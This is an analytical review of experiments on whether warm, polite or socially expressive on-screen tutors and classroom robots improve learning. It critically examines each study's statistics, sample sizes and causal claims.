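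Other studies in the review show problems at a later step in the sequence, where students' responses to the agent should lead to learning. In one, a better voice made students trust the agent more but did not reliably improve their learning. In another, an expressive voice made students feel that they had learned much more, but their scores rose only slightly. A study of lessons on genetically modified food found that students who believed the agent's explanations learned more, but trust in the agent itself did not predict learning. The link between belief and learning is a correlation, and understanding may have led to belief, since students who understood an explanation had more reason to believe it.

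The best evidence that rapport improves learning comes from an experiment with an agent that sympathised as soon as a student became frustrated. Students felt more supported, spent more time on the tasks and scored higher on a quiz, which is the sequence the theory predicts. However, a well-timed "don't worry, this is normal" might keep students working even if they feel nothing for the agent, and we can't know from one short experiment whether they would return to it the next week.

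Trust can also hinder learning. In a physics class, students who trusted ChatGPT more also rated its wrong answers as more accurate. If rapport makes students accept a tutor's good corrections, it will presumably make them accept bad ones too.

The review also summarizes some studies inconsistently. In their results, Nouwen and colleagues report a study in which students did not find an agent more credible when it explicitly corrected a misconception, but in their discussion they cite the same study as evidence that such corrections increased credibility. They also describe a storytelling experiment in which more realistic characters were not rated more credible, but later write that realism raised credibility. Their design advice therefore needs checking against the original experiments.

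The theory is hard to refute because it applies only when the teaching is good. Its defenders can credit the relationship if scores rise with a warm agent and blame the teaching if they don't. The word "directly" causes a similar problem. If warmth makes Ruth practise longer and the practice improves her algebra, warmth has raised her test score, and it matters little to her that the effect was indirect.

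Researchers could test the theory by giving students either a warm or a neutral tutor, with either good or poor explanations, and testing all four groups later without help. The theory predicts that warmth will raise scores only when the explanations are good. If warmth raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations with good explanations and not at all with poor ones, the experiment would need about 780 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. The total, more than 3,100 students, is slightly more than in all 43 studies that Schroeder and colleagues pooled.

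## Experiments that vary how friendly an on-screen tutor is

Since the 1990s, researchers have used scripted tutors in experiments that change only the tutor's manner and keep the lesson the same. Few of these programs are still in use, and they would seem stiff to a student used to chatting with an LLM, but their wording is easy to control. In one chemistry tutor, the direct hint was "Convert the units of the first item now" and the polite one was "Let's convert the units of the first item", so both groups of students got the same chemistry.

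### Herman the Bug and the persona effect

Much of the early interest in on-screen characters came from *The Persona Effect* (Lester, Converse and colleagues, 1997), an experiment with a cartoon insect called Herman the Bug. Herman was talkative and slightly grumpy, and he flew around the screen and dived into plants. He advised children as they designed plants to survive in particular conditions, for example by choosing large leaves for a place with little sunlight. One hundred pupils, aged 12 on average, each spent about an hour with one of five versions of Herman. They answered the same 13 multiple-choice questions before and after.

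All five versions looked and sounded alike and congratulated the children on correct choices. They differed in the advice they gave. One explained principles through speech and animation, one through speech alone, and one only told the child which part to pick. A fourth combined these kinds of advice, and a muted version gave none.

The children liked all the versions of Herman about equally, but their test scores improved most with the three that explained principles. The gains were smaller with the muted version and the one that just told children what to pick. On a five-point scale, the children gave the muted Herman 4.1 for entertainment, against an average of 4.0 for all versions. They also gave it 4.5 for the usefulness of its advice, the same as the version that gave the most advice. Since the muted Herman didn't advise them on their designs, they were probably rating the program as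 a whole.

Lester and colleagues defined the persona effect as the strong positive effect of a lifelike character on how students perceive their learning experience. Their experiment could not establish even that effect, because every child had a version of the character, Herman, and there was no comparison group. They suggested testing a version without a character in a follow-up study. Their test statistic for the overall improvement in scores (F = 2.88) corresponds to p ≈ 0.09, but they report p < 0.05, so there may be a misprint.

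Later researchers sometimes gave the persona effect a stronger meaning. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe it as a finding that an agent with a lifelike persona made learning easier, whereas the original definition was about students' opinions.

Moreno, Mayer, Lester and colleagues (2001) ran five experiments with a plant-design lesson, the first two of which compared learning with and without an on-screen character. College students in the first experiment and seventh-grade pupils in the second either learned from a character who spoke to them or saw the same graphics and read the same explanations on the screen. Those with the character found the lesson more interesting and did better on transfer tests but not on retention tests, as social agency theory predicts.

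However, the students with a character also heard the explanations, while the others had to read them. Two of the later experiments separated the voice from the picture, one with a fictional character and one with a video of a human face. Spoken explanations led to better retention and transfer than written ones, and showing the character made no difference to either. Speech may have helped because students could listen without looking away from the plant, which would not be a social benefit.

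### Polite and direct tutors

The politeness experiments come closest to changing only warmth. Wang and colleagues taught students to use the Virtual Factory Teaching System, a program for modelling factories. A human tutor in the background chose what help to give, and the software set the wording. A student might hear "Save the factory now" in the direct version and "Do you want to save the factory now?" in the polite version. An animated character spoke the sentence in a synthetic voice.

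On a problem-solving test afterwards, the polite group averaged 19.5 and the direct group 15.6 (p = 0.04), an effect of about d = 0.7, which is very large for a change of wording. The effect is probably smaller in general, for several reasons. The researchers analysed only 37 of the 51 students, and the 14 they left out included students with very extreme personality profiles and students who could do the task without help. They didn't test what students knew beforehand, so one group may have been stronger from the start. With 20 students in one group and 17 in the other, a difference had to exceed about 0.67 standard deviations, which is already a large effect, to be significant.

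The researchers also asked students whether they liked the tutor. The group sizes below, and the scores of students who disliked the tutor or had no preference, are inferred from the published averages.

| Tutor | Average score of students who liked it | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 20.3 (12 students) | 18.1 (8 students) |
| Direct | 15.5 (8 students) | 15.8 (9 students) |

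The polite tutor was not much more popular than the direct one (60% of students liked it, compared with 47%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Students who liked the direct tutor scored no higher than those who didn't. If liking a tutor were enough to improve learning, they should have done better. The groups are tiny, but these figures suggest that polite wording helped for reasons that had little to do with how much students liked the tutor. Perhaps a hint phrased as a question makes a student think about the answer, in which case the benefit came more from better teaching than from warmth.

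Wang and Johnson (2008), in *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, tried the same idea with Tactical Iraqi, a program that teaches Iraqi Arabic to military personnel. They recruited adults in Los Angeles through online advertisements and gave them an hour of training on each of two consecutive days. When a learner made a mistake, the direct tutor might write "No, that means 'This is a sergeant.' Try again." The polite tutor said that people usually find the question hard, then suggested trying again together. The feedback appeared as text from a character that didn't move or speak.

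The 25 people in the polite group averaged 7.1 on the final quizzes and the 25 in the direct group averaged 6.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). The polite group did better on questions that required a spoken answer (5.1 against 3.6, p = 0.04) and somewhat worse on multiple choice (1.9 against 2.7, p = 0.18). They also gained more confidence in their ability to learn the language. Speaking a foreign language into a microphone is embarrassing, so tact may matter more there than in a multiple-choice exercise. But Wang and Johnson compared several kinds of question, and one significant result among them is weak evidence.

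The scores are also hard to interpret because each person took quizzes only for the lessons they had reached, so people who moved through the course faster faced more questions and could earn more points. Politeness theory also predicts that learners with the polite tutor would feel more autonomy, because that tutor makes suggestions instead of giving orders, but the two groups reported almost exactly the same autonomy.

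*A politeness effect in learning with web-based intelligent tutors* (McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer, 2011) provides some of the best evidence, because it includes a delayed test. College students used the chemistry tutor to learn stoichiometry, the calculation of how much of each substance a reaction uses or produces. Students who knew little chemistry did better after using the polite tutor, by 0.78 standard deviations on an immediate test and 0.51 on the delayed one. Those who already knew a lot tended to do worse with it, by 0.47 on the immediate test and 0.13 on the delayed one.

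Averages can hide results like these. If half of a class knows little chemistry and half knows a lot, the average effect on the immediate test is roughly (0.78 − 0.47)/2, or 0.16. A researcher who reported only this average would conclude that politeness makes hardly any difference, although it may have helped one half considerably and hindered the other.

The benefit for beginners did not appear in a classroom study. In *Polite web-based intelligent tutors* (2011), McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer tested the tutor with 132 high-school students. Those who used the polite version did no better on an immediate or a delayed test, even if they had scored low on a questionnaire about their chemistry knowledge. Wang and Johnson mention that an earlier attempt by McLaren to reproduce the politeness effect in classrooms also failed.

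A trial with 132 students in two equal groups would usually detect an effect of 0.5 but could easily miss one of 0.2. The classroom result therefore makes it unlikely that the effect for students in general is as large as in the factory experiment, but a small effect is still possible. Students in a classroom also have a teacher and friends around them, whose tone may matter so much more that they hardly notice the wording of a hint.

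### Nods, voices and conversation

People also build rapport without words, by smiling and nodding while the other person speaks. In an experiment by Krämer, Karacora and colleagues (2016), included in the review by Nouwen and colleagues, well-timed smiles and nods from a virtual instructor improved students' effort and performance but not their feeling of rapport or their motivation. Krämer and colleagues also varied the instructor's gender to find out whether a friendly male instructor could help close the gender gap in science and mathematics. They compared the benefit of the rapport behaviour to that of learning face to face with a human instructor.

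This result fits poorly with the idea that students learn more because they feel a connection. A student can also learn from a nod that she is on the right track, which is useful whether or not she finds the nod friendly.

*Impact of Experiencing Misrecognition by Teachable Agents on Learning and Rapport* (Asano, Litman and colleagues, 2023) found that students whom a program misheard more often reported no less rapport with its on-screen character and learned no less. The analysis covered 38 undergraduates, who spent half an hour teaching ratio problems by voice to a character called Emma and then rated their rapport with her on items about attention, positivity and coordination. Speech recognition errors changed Emma's reply in about 15% of turns, and these errors were almost uncorrelated with rapport (r = −0.02). If coordination matters as much to rapport as Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal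 proposed, students who experienced more errors should have felt less close to her.

Only errors that stopped a student from reaching the next step were correlated with lower rapport, and that correlation was just short of significance (r = −0.32, p = 0.051). Students may tolerate a misunderstanding as long as the conversation keeps going. But this was a correlation in a small group, and several students had full marks before they started, so their scores could not rise.

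Changing an agent's voice has produced one of the clearest gaps between how students feel about a lesson and how well they do on a test. Fountoukidou, Matzat and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of an artificial agent's vocal expressiveness on immediacy and learning*, randomly assigned people to an agent with a flat voice or a lively one, which was faster and varied more in pitch. The lively voice made the agent seem psychologically closer, and students who heard it had a better opinion of the lesson and felt they had learned more. Their test scores were only slightly higher, and the researchers describe the support for a real gain in knowledge as partial.

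The lively voice was a great success if judged by how much these students said they had learned. Fountoukidou and colleagues traced part of the effect to motivation. Students who felt closer to the agent were more motivated, and more motivated students had warmer attitudes to what they were learning. This analysis explained attitudes rather than test scores, and the links it found are correlations even though the researchers assigned the voices at random.

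*The impact and implications of virtual character expressiveness on learning* reports a more favourable result. Learners with a verbally expressive agent scored higher on an exam and rated the agent better at interacting. The researcher did not assign learners to the agents at random (a quasi-experiment), so the two groups may have differed from the start.

A lively manner may also suit some roles better than others. Nouwen and colleagues describe an experiment with children by Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in which an agent playing a fellow pupil was more engaging with a warm, enthusiastic voice, while an agent playing a teacher was more effective with a calm one. If this holds more widely, "be friendly" is too vague an instruction for a designer, because a cheerful voice might suit a study companion but seem wrong in a tutor explaining why an answer is incorrect.

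There is less evidence on conversation that isn't part of the lesson. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Bickmore in which people liked an animated agent that responded to them socially, but the study reported no significant learning gains. In their own experiment, they left out other ways people build rapport because more conversation would have meant more contact with the tutor, and they could not have told whether the politeness or the extra contact had helped. Any test of small talk must likewise separate its effect from that of the extra contact.

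Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had an agent make brief remarks about itself that were related to the task. Nouwen and colleagues report that students felt closer to this agent, trusted its competence more and accepted its feedback more readily, especially when the feedback was negative. This counts against the worry that friendship makes correction harder to accept, although accepting a correction is only a step towards learning from it.

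### Praise, encouragement and sympathy

Experiments on tutors that show warmth by encouraging students and noticing when they are upset have had mixed results. The differences between the experiments offer some hints about when this support works.

Ba, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the effects of a pedagogical agent with dual-channel emotional cues*, compared an agent that expressed emotion through both its appearance and its voice with a neutral agent and with a neutral voice without an on-screen character. Most of the studies in the meta-analyses lack this comparison. Among the 66 students at a Chinese university, those with the expressive agent reported stronger emotion than those with the neutral agent and did better on a transfer test than both other groups. They did not find the task any easier or harder. With about 22 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect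 only effects of about 0.85 or more, so the true benefit is probably smaller than the measured one.

Lang, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Roles of Pedagogical Agent's Emotional Support*, ran two experiments with a tutoring system. In the first, 60 people worked with either a supportive or a non-supportive agent. Those with the supportive agent were less frustrated and learned more, but were no more interested in the work for its own sake. This reverses the usual pattern in research on emotional agents, where motivation rises more than test scores do.

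The second experiment suggests how the support might have helped. Lang and colleagues recorded what 30 people did after each emotion. With the supportive agent, people chose more suitable strategies after feeling frustrated or surprised, and were less likely to use a poor strategy after feeling confused or enjoying themselves. Without support, these emotions more often led to a wrong answer, or the negative ones kept coming back. So the agent may have helped people recover from a bad moment without making them more interested in the subject. Thirty people is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and the analysis only describes the order of events, so it can't show that the change in strategy caused the higher scores.

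Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning*, got much less encouraging results. They gave 112 university students 15 multiple-choice questions on the immune system, with a written explanation after each answer. Half of the students also heard praise when they were right ("You're doing great!") and encouragement when they were wrong. Separately, about half saw a talking man's head and shoulders next to the explanation. This gave four groups of 26 to 31 students, who took a test without the system about ten minutes after finishing the questions.

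| What students got with the explanations | Felt effort (1 to 9) | Total time on explanations | Retention (out of 18) | Transfer (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5.0 | 443 seconds | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| Praise and encouragement | 5.6 | 188 seconds | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| Talking head | 5.3 | 159 seconds | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Both | 5.6 | 166 seconds | 9.1 | 11.4 |

Students who heard the praise rated their engagement higher (p = 0.035). They didn't report a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling that someone is there with them, and they were no happier. Praise had no significant effect on retention, or on transfer across all four groups. But among students with no talking head, those who heard praise scored a quarter lower on transfer than those who didn't (p = 0.039).

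Praise raised students' answers to the "engagement" question, which asked how much mental effort they thought they had put in. But without the talking head, praise also cut the time the software recorded them spending on explanations, from about 30 seconds per question to about 13. Perhaps students took a cheerful "You're doing great!" as a sign that they could move on. If so, the praise interfered with the part of the lesson they had most to learn from.

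This explanation depends heavily on one group. The 27 students who got neither praise nor the talking head spent more than twice as long reading the explanations as any other group and had the best transfer scores, while the other three groups barely differed. If a few unusually diligent people were in that group by chance, they would have made both the praise and the talking head look harmful. This is quite possible, because the group's reading times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 360 seconds. The test of whether praise had a different effect with and without the talking head was also not significant for transfer (p = 0.072), so the praised students' lower score justifies further study but doesn't establish that praise is harmful.

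One of the three items used to measure social presence was "I enjoy learning in this kind of environment", which a student could agree with while feeling alone. The finding that praise did not raise social presence may therefore be weak evidence about whether students felt any connection with the tutor.

Tang and colleagues suggest that students heard the fixed phrases as mechanical rather than as genuine care. Timing may partly explain the difference. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, praise or encouragement followed every answer, whatever the student was feeling. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that their agent, which sympathised with frustrated students, was more effective when it responded at once than when it waited or responded only after a failure. Nouwen and colleagues add that students remembered and transferred more when the agent also tried to change their mood,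 and that transfer was best when it both sympathised and tried to change their mood. In another experiment in their review, sympathy that only mirrored a learner's fear could prolong it. Sympathy may help most when it responds to something that has just happened and then turns the student back to the problem.

### How often feelings, effort and scores rose together

The table below sorts ten of these experiments by their effects on students' feelings and scores. It leaves out the experiments with Herman the Bug and the plant lesson, which changed the advice or the way students received it, and the quasi-experiment on verbal expressiveness. "Feelings" covers whatever the researchers asked about, such as liking, rapport, frustration or confidence.

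| Feelings | Scores | Number of experiments | Which ones | Effort, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Higher | 3 | Ba and colleagues; the first experiment of Lang and colleagues; Wang, Gong and colleagues on sympathy | More time on the tasks with immediate sympathy |
| Better | No clear overall gain | 2 | Wang and Johnson; Fountoukidou and colleagues | |
| No clear difference | Higher | 2 | Wang and colleagues on factory software; Krämer and colleagues | More effort with smiles and nods |
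| No clear difference | No gain | 1 | Tang and colleagues | Higher felt effort, less time on explanations |
| Not reported | Depended on the student | 2 | McLaren and colleagues in the laboratory and the classroom | |

Feelings and scores improved together in three of the eight experiments that reported both. In four, one improved without the other. Only three of the eight also reported effort, and all three measures improved in just one of those. This count is crude because it treats a difference that narrowly missed significance in a small group as no difference, and some of the disagreement must be due to chance. Still, if students learned more from friendly tutors because they liked them, we would expect feelings and scores to improve together more consistently.

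### Which students gained

Politeness theory predicts that tact matters most to students who often need correcting, and several results are consistent with this. In the factory experiment, students with no engineering background scored 18.8 with the polite tutor and 14.1 with the direct one (p = 0.02), while Wang and colleagues saw little difference among the nine engineers. Students who received at least 20 pieces of feedback also scored higher with the polite tutor (18.2 against 13.8), but the difference was smaller among the 11 who received fewer. The published averages imply that those 11 students averaged about 22 with the polite tutor and 20 with the direct one, so they probably needed the least help.

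The results of the chemistry experiments partly agree. Students with little prior knowledge benefited from a friendlier tutor in the laboratory but not in the classroom. In the classroom, the students who made the most errors while using the tutor benefited.

Sorting students by their errors or by the amount of feedback they received is risky because both depend on what happens during the lesson. If the polite tutor helps some weak students stop making mistakes, they leave the "most errors" group on the polite side, while similar students stay in it on the direct side. The two groups are then no longer comparable. Sorting students by a pretest avoids this problem, and in the classroom that method showed no benefit from the polite tutor.

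Students' preferences made a large difference in the factory experiment. Those who said they preferred indirect help scored 20.4 with the polite tutor and 13.0 with the direct one, but there were only 13 of them. Wang and colleagues also divided their 37 students in many other ways, including by computer skills and personality, and some of these comparisons would show large differences by chance alone. Wang and Johnson found no effect of the same preference in the language experiment, but students' answers to the questions measuring it were so inconsistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.29) that the experiment could hardly have detected one.

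In the language experiment, the effect of politeness also depended on education (p = 0.04). More educated learners seemed to do better with the polite tutor, averaging 10.8 against 6.8 with the other version, while less educated learners scored about the same with either. This doesn't directly contradict the chemistry results, since having a degree is different from knowing Arabic, but it is a reason not to treat the idea that politeness helps weaker students most as settled.

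If the laboratory results for chemistry are right, a tutor should adapt its manner to the student. Ruth, who often gets equations wrong, might learn more from "Let's check that sign together", while a classmate who rarely makes mistakes might do better with "Check the sign". The tutor could tell them apart with a short test at the start. To find out whether this works, researchers would have to compare an adaptive tutor with one that is always polite and one that is always direct, then test all the students later without help.

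## Experiments with robot tutors for children

A robot tutor can turn to look at a child, lean towards her or wave as she sits down, so immediacy theory predicts that its warmth will help more than that of a tutor in a chat window. Researchers have also run most of these experiments in schools, with children of the age a robot would teach, whereas many experiments with on-screen characters used university students. The main weakness of the robot experiments is their small samples, because each child usually has to sit with the robot alone.

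The robots in these experiments couldn't reliably understand a child's speech, so researchers had the child answer on a touchscreen or had a hidden person choose some of the robot's replies from a script. The robots could be very expressive, but they were far less able than an LLM tutor to respond to what a child had just said.

### Prime numbers with a social and an asocial robot

In the 2015 experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, 45 children aged 7 and 8 practised dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Most of them then learned to recognise a prime number by checking that none of the four divides it. None of the children had met prime numbers before. The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, faced the child across a large touchscreen. Before and after the lesson, the children sorted 12 numbers into "prime" and "not prime", so guessing would score about 6.

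The researchers modelled the social robot on a human tutor. It used the child's name, looked back when the child looked at it, waved as it said hello and had eight feedback phrases. The asocial robot looked up and to the side to avoid the child's eyes, never used the child's name and had only two feedback phrases. It made the same gestures at the wrong moments, such as waving halfway through a sentence. A third group had no robot and heard the asocial robot's script from the touchscreen's speakers. A fourth group of 11 only practised division, without lessons or a test on primes.

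| Tutor | Children | Score before (out of 12) | Score after | p-value for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 11 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.33 |
| Asocial robot | 11 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 0.03 |
| Social robot | 12 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 0.13 |

Kennedy and colleagues predicted that children would learn more from the social robot, but only the children with the asocial robot improved significantly. Their paper, *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard*, presents this as evidence that social behaviour can harm learning.

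The evidence that children learned more from the asocial robot is weak. Kennedy and colleagues found a significant gain in one group but not in the other, which doesn't show that the groups differ, and they report no direct test of one robot against the other. Their published figures imply that children gained about 0.85 points more with the asocial robot, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.6 to 3.3 (p ≈ 0.5), so the social robot could have been somewhat better or much worse. They also note that two or three children doing unusually well or badly could change which results were significant.

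The two robots also taught differently. Every child practised 24 divisions in the second round, but the social robot gave more practice on whichever divisor the child had got wrong earlier. It repeated a lesson only after a mistake, while the asocial robot repeated every lesson once, so children with the asocial robot heard twice as many reminders (44 in total, against 22). Kennedy and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because children who got fewer reminders from the social robot tended to improve more (r = −0.42). But those children had made fewer mistakes, so they were probably stronger at division, and we can't tell from the correlation whether extra reminders would have helped.

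### Supportive behaviour and friendly speech

Five years earlier, Saerbeck, Schut and colleagues (2010) found the opposite in *Expressive Robots in Education*. They used the iCat, a cat-shaped robot with a mechanical face, to teach 16 children aged 10 and 11 some Toki Pona, an artificial language of 118 words. A supportive version of the robot said "we" instead of "you", nodded or shook its head, looked happy at right answers and sad at wrong ones, and told children not to worry. A neutral version gave the same lesson with predictable movements and plain verbal feedback.

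Children with the supportive robot scored 3.09 on a language test right after the lesson, against 2.59 with the neutral one (p = 0.002). Saerbeck and colleagues don't explain how they turned answers to 15 multiple-choice questions into these scores, but the difference is about 1.8 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. The supportive group also reported more motivation and sat closer to the robot. They spent about four minutes longer on the lesson, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

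Besides showing warmth, the supportive robot used its gaze to direct children to the learning materials, while the neutral robot ordered them to look. The supportive robot's nods also served as feedback, like those of the on-screen instructor in the experiment by Krämer and colleagues. The robot experiment therefore supports the combination of these behaviours, but does not show that the friendly ones helped.

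In *Social Robot Tutoring for Child Second Language Learning*, Kennedy, Baxter and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of a robot's friendly speech separately from its other behaviour. A Nao robot taught 40 children, aged 8 or 9, when French nouns take "le" and when they take "la". Its gaze and gestures were the same for everyone. With half of the children, it used their names, told them about itself, asked about their hobbies, checked whether they were following and praised them more warmly. Another 27 children took the tests without any teaching.

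The children clearly noticed the friendlier speech, but their test scores hardly differed between the two versions. On a questionnaire about how the robot talked to them, they rated the friendlier version 44.9 and the plainer one 31.2 (p < 0.001).

| Group | Before (out of 12) | Straight after | The following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly speech | 3.65 | 7.00 | 6.58 |
| Plain speech | 3.65 | 7.45 | 6.84 |
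| No teaching | 3.96 | not tested | 3.89 |

This is one of the better tests of warmth in the research on robot tutors. Most questions used words that weren't in the lesson, so children had to apply the rules, and they didn't know the later test was coming. But with 20 children in each group, friendly speech could still have raised the gain by about 0.5 standard deviations or lowered it by about 0.8.

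The robot asked children six times how they were getting on with the material, and they always said they had understood. They then got about five of the 12 questions wrong. They may have hidden their confusion to be polite, which is a worry with friendly tutors, or they may really have thought they had understood.

Other researchers have also found that children respond to a sociable robot without learning more from it. *The Impact of Robot Tutor Nonverbal Social Behavior on Child Learning* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2017) describes an experiment in which children preferred a robot that made sociable remarks as they worked, but learned no more with it. In another, a robot that acted curious made children more curious but didn't improve their learning.

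### Do weaker pupils need a neutral robot?

Konijn and Hoorn (2020) suggested in *Robot tutor and pupils' educational ability* that the results conflict because a sociable robot distracts weaker pupils but gives stronger ones welcome variety. At a Dutch primary school, 86 pupils aged 8 to 10 practised the 6, 7, 8 and 9 times tables with a Nao robot for five minutes a week over three weeks. The social version greeted pupils by name, followed their faces, gestured and cheered right answers. The neutral version kept still and said "correct" or "wrong". Within a week of the last session, pupils took the school's ordinary test, in which they had four minutes to answer as many of 140 multiplications as they could.

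| Pupils | Extra correct answers, neutral robot | Extra correct answers, social robot |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | 9.5 (25 pupils) | 10.2 (18 pupils) |
| Below average | 4.4 (16 pupils) | 2.2 (27 pupils) |
| All | 7.5 (41 pupils) | 5.4 (45 pupils) |

Konijn and Hoorn's main analysis showed no significant difference between their two robots (p = 0.87) and no sign that the difference depended on ability (p > 0.77). They nevertheless conclude that pupils who were below average at multiplication benefited more from the neutral robot, based on a follow-up test on those pupils with a reported p-value of 0.010. But the averages in their table differ by only 2.2 answers, and the standard deviation of these pupils' gains was about 19, which gives p ≈ 0.7. The reported test also has 25 degrees of freedom, whereas a comparison of these 43 pupils would have 41. They acknowledge that their subgroups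 were too small for firm conclusions.

This experiment gives little reason to believe the idea, but it may still be right, since cognitive load theory also predicts that distraction most harms students who find the material hard. The experiment is better evidence about pupils in general, and the robot's manner made almost no difference to how they did on a test taken days later.

### Robots that stay in the classroom

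A child who meets a robot only once may be too excited to behave as she would with a familiar tutor. Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017), in *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, left a Nao robot in each of two British classrooms for two weeks, with no researchers present during lessons. Each of the 59 children, aged 7 and 8, worked with the robot three or four times, for about five minutes at a time. Together they sorted pictures on a touchscreen. Some pictures were about the Stone Age, which was new to the children, and others were about times tables.

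In one class, the robot behaved the same way with every child. In the other, it used the children's names, spoke in a friendlier way, looked back at them and adjusted its speed and accuracy to theirs. It also repeated any set of pictures on which a child had got fewer than about two-thirds right. Like the social robot in the prime-number experiment, this robot was both warmer and better at choosing what to practise.

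Baxter and colleagues report that children learned more about the Stone Age from the personalised robot. Yet average scores rose from 73% to 81% with that robot and from 76% to 80% with the other, so the classes finished almost level. The reported advantage depends on a measure called normalised gain, which divides a child's improvement by the most she could have improved:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

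Normalised gain accounts for how little room children who start near the top have to improve, but it gives small drops in their scores a very large weight. If one child goes from 12 to 18 out of 24 and another drops from 23 to 20, their normalised gains are 6/12 = 0.5 and −3/1 = −3. The average is −1.25, although together they answered three more questions correctly than before. Something similar probably happened in the class with the ordinary robot, where the average normalised gain was −0.38 even though the average score rose.

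The children's spelling scores are another reason for caution. Neither robot taught spelling, but scores on the weekly spelling test rose from 62% to 80% in the class with the personalised robot and fell from 65% to 53% in the other class (p = 0.001 for the difference at the end). Baxter and colleagues say the robot's benefits may have spread to other work. It seems more likely that something else differed between the classes, such as the teaching, and this could also have affected the Stone Age scores. Because each robot was used in only one class, the study can't separate the robot's effect from other differences between the classes.

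The classes gave similar ratings for enjoyment, social support and the sense that the robot was a social partner, so the personalised robot was not clearly better liked. If it did teach better, the extra practice is at least as likely a reason as a stronger relationship.

### Closeness and vocabulary

Work at the MIT Media Lab comes closer to measuring rapport itself. *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) analysed data from 17 children aged 4 to 6, who each had eight storytelling sessions with a fluffy robot. The robot told stories containing 24 target words, and the children then told their own stories. On average, the children recognised 13.4 of the words before the sessions and 18.9 afterwards.

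Kory-Westlund and Breazeal measured rapport by language style matching, which compares how two speakers use function words such as "the" and "and". People who get on well tend to become more alike in how they use these words. Children whose style matched the robot's more closely also copied more of its phrases (r = 0.67 in the first four sessions). Children who copied more phrases tended to score higher on the final vocabulary test (r = 0.51, p = 0.052), but this correlation did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing so many relationships. Style matching was not significantly related to vocabulary scores, so the study found no direct link between rapport and learning.

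Even a strong correlation would have other explanations. A child who already speaks well can tell a longer story, with more chances to repeat the robot's phrases, and will also do better on a vocabulary test. These correlations used children's final scores rather than their improvement, so words they knew at the start could have contributed. Style matching was also stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between the first and second halves of the study, so it may reflect how a child talks to anyone more than a growing bond with this robot.

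Kory Westlund's *Kids' relationships and learning with social robots* describes a larger study, in which 49 children had eight sessions of stories and conversation with a robot. Half met a "relational" robot that matched their pitch and speaking rate, remembered what they had done together and chose stories for them. The other half met a robot that was just as friendly and expressive but did none of this. Children with the relational robot felt closer to it, told it more about themselves and were more likely to say goodbye to it. Across the study, children who felt closer to the robot learned more words, and this link was stronger in the relational group.

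Because children were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that the robot's behaviour affected how close they felt to it. It doesn't show that closeness led to learning, since a sociable, talkative child may both make friends with the robot and pick up words easily. The most direct evidence that closeness helped would be a higher average vocabulary gain in the relational group, but Kory Westlund reports only the correlations.

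Such a difference would be hard to detect in any case. If the relational behaviour raised closeness by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of closeness raised vocabulary by 0.4 standard deviations, the relational group would score only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 standard deviations higher on vocabulary. With 49 children, the study would have about a one in ten chance of finding that difference significant.

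### Why the results conflict

Putting the results on the same scale removes much of the apparent conflict between them. The table uses the published figures from the four experiments that compared a warmer robot with a plainer one, child by child. A positive number means children did better with the warmer robot.

| Lesson | Number of children compared | Difference in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
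|---|---|---|
| Toki Pona (2010) | 16 | 1.8 (about 0.7 to 3.0) |
| Prime numbers (2015) | 23 | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.5) |
| French articles (2016) | 40 | −0.15 (−0.8 to 0.5) |
| Times tables (2020) | 86 | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) |

The three experiments with a Nao are consistent with one another. Pooling them gives a difference of about −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.2. This rules out a large average benefit from making that robot friendlier in short lessons, but a small benefit or a moderate harm is still possible. The Toki Pona result differs from the others by more than chance would easily explain (p ≈ 0.002). Its size is still doubtful, because with 16 children only a difference above about 1.1 standard deviations would have been significant.

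The task may be part of the reason. Konijn and Hoorn cite a review in which expressive robots helped children with vocabulary and speaking more than with technical skills such as grammar. The Toki Pona lessons included vocabulary and pronunciation, while the French lesson mostly taught a grammatical rule and the other two taught arithmetic. An earlier study by Kory Westlund and colleagues fits this pattern, as children learned more vocabulary from a robot with an expressive voice. Similarly, learners with the polite Arabic tutor did better only on spoken answers.

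Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme propose another reason, that a robot's social cues have to fit together. Their 2017 paper compared five tutors on the prime-number lesson: the two robots from 2015, a third designed to show as much closeness as possible, a fourth designed to show as little as possible, and a human. In addition, 157 adults watched short clips and rated how much each tutor gestured, looked at the child and so on. Tutors with higher ratings tended to produce larger gains, but with only five tutors the correlation of 0.70 was not significant (p = 0.19).

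The ratings also affect how the 2015 experiment should be interpreted. Adults rated the social robot 49.0 and the asocial robot 48.5, which is nearly the same. The asocial robot made just as many gestures but at odd times, so the experiment tested the robot's timing more than its warmth.

The proposed explanation is that when a Nao gazes and gestures like a person, children also expect a person's facial expressions, and its rigid face puts them off. The iCat could smile and frown, which would help explain its better result. But waving in the middle of a sentence is also a mismatch, and the robot that did so produced larger gains than the other three robots. The researchers measured the match between a robot's cues by how consistently adults answered the questionnaire, which does not reflect timing. The explanation also remains a hypothesis because two factors can fairly easily be made to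 fit the results of five tutors.

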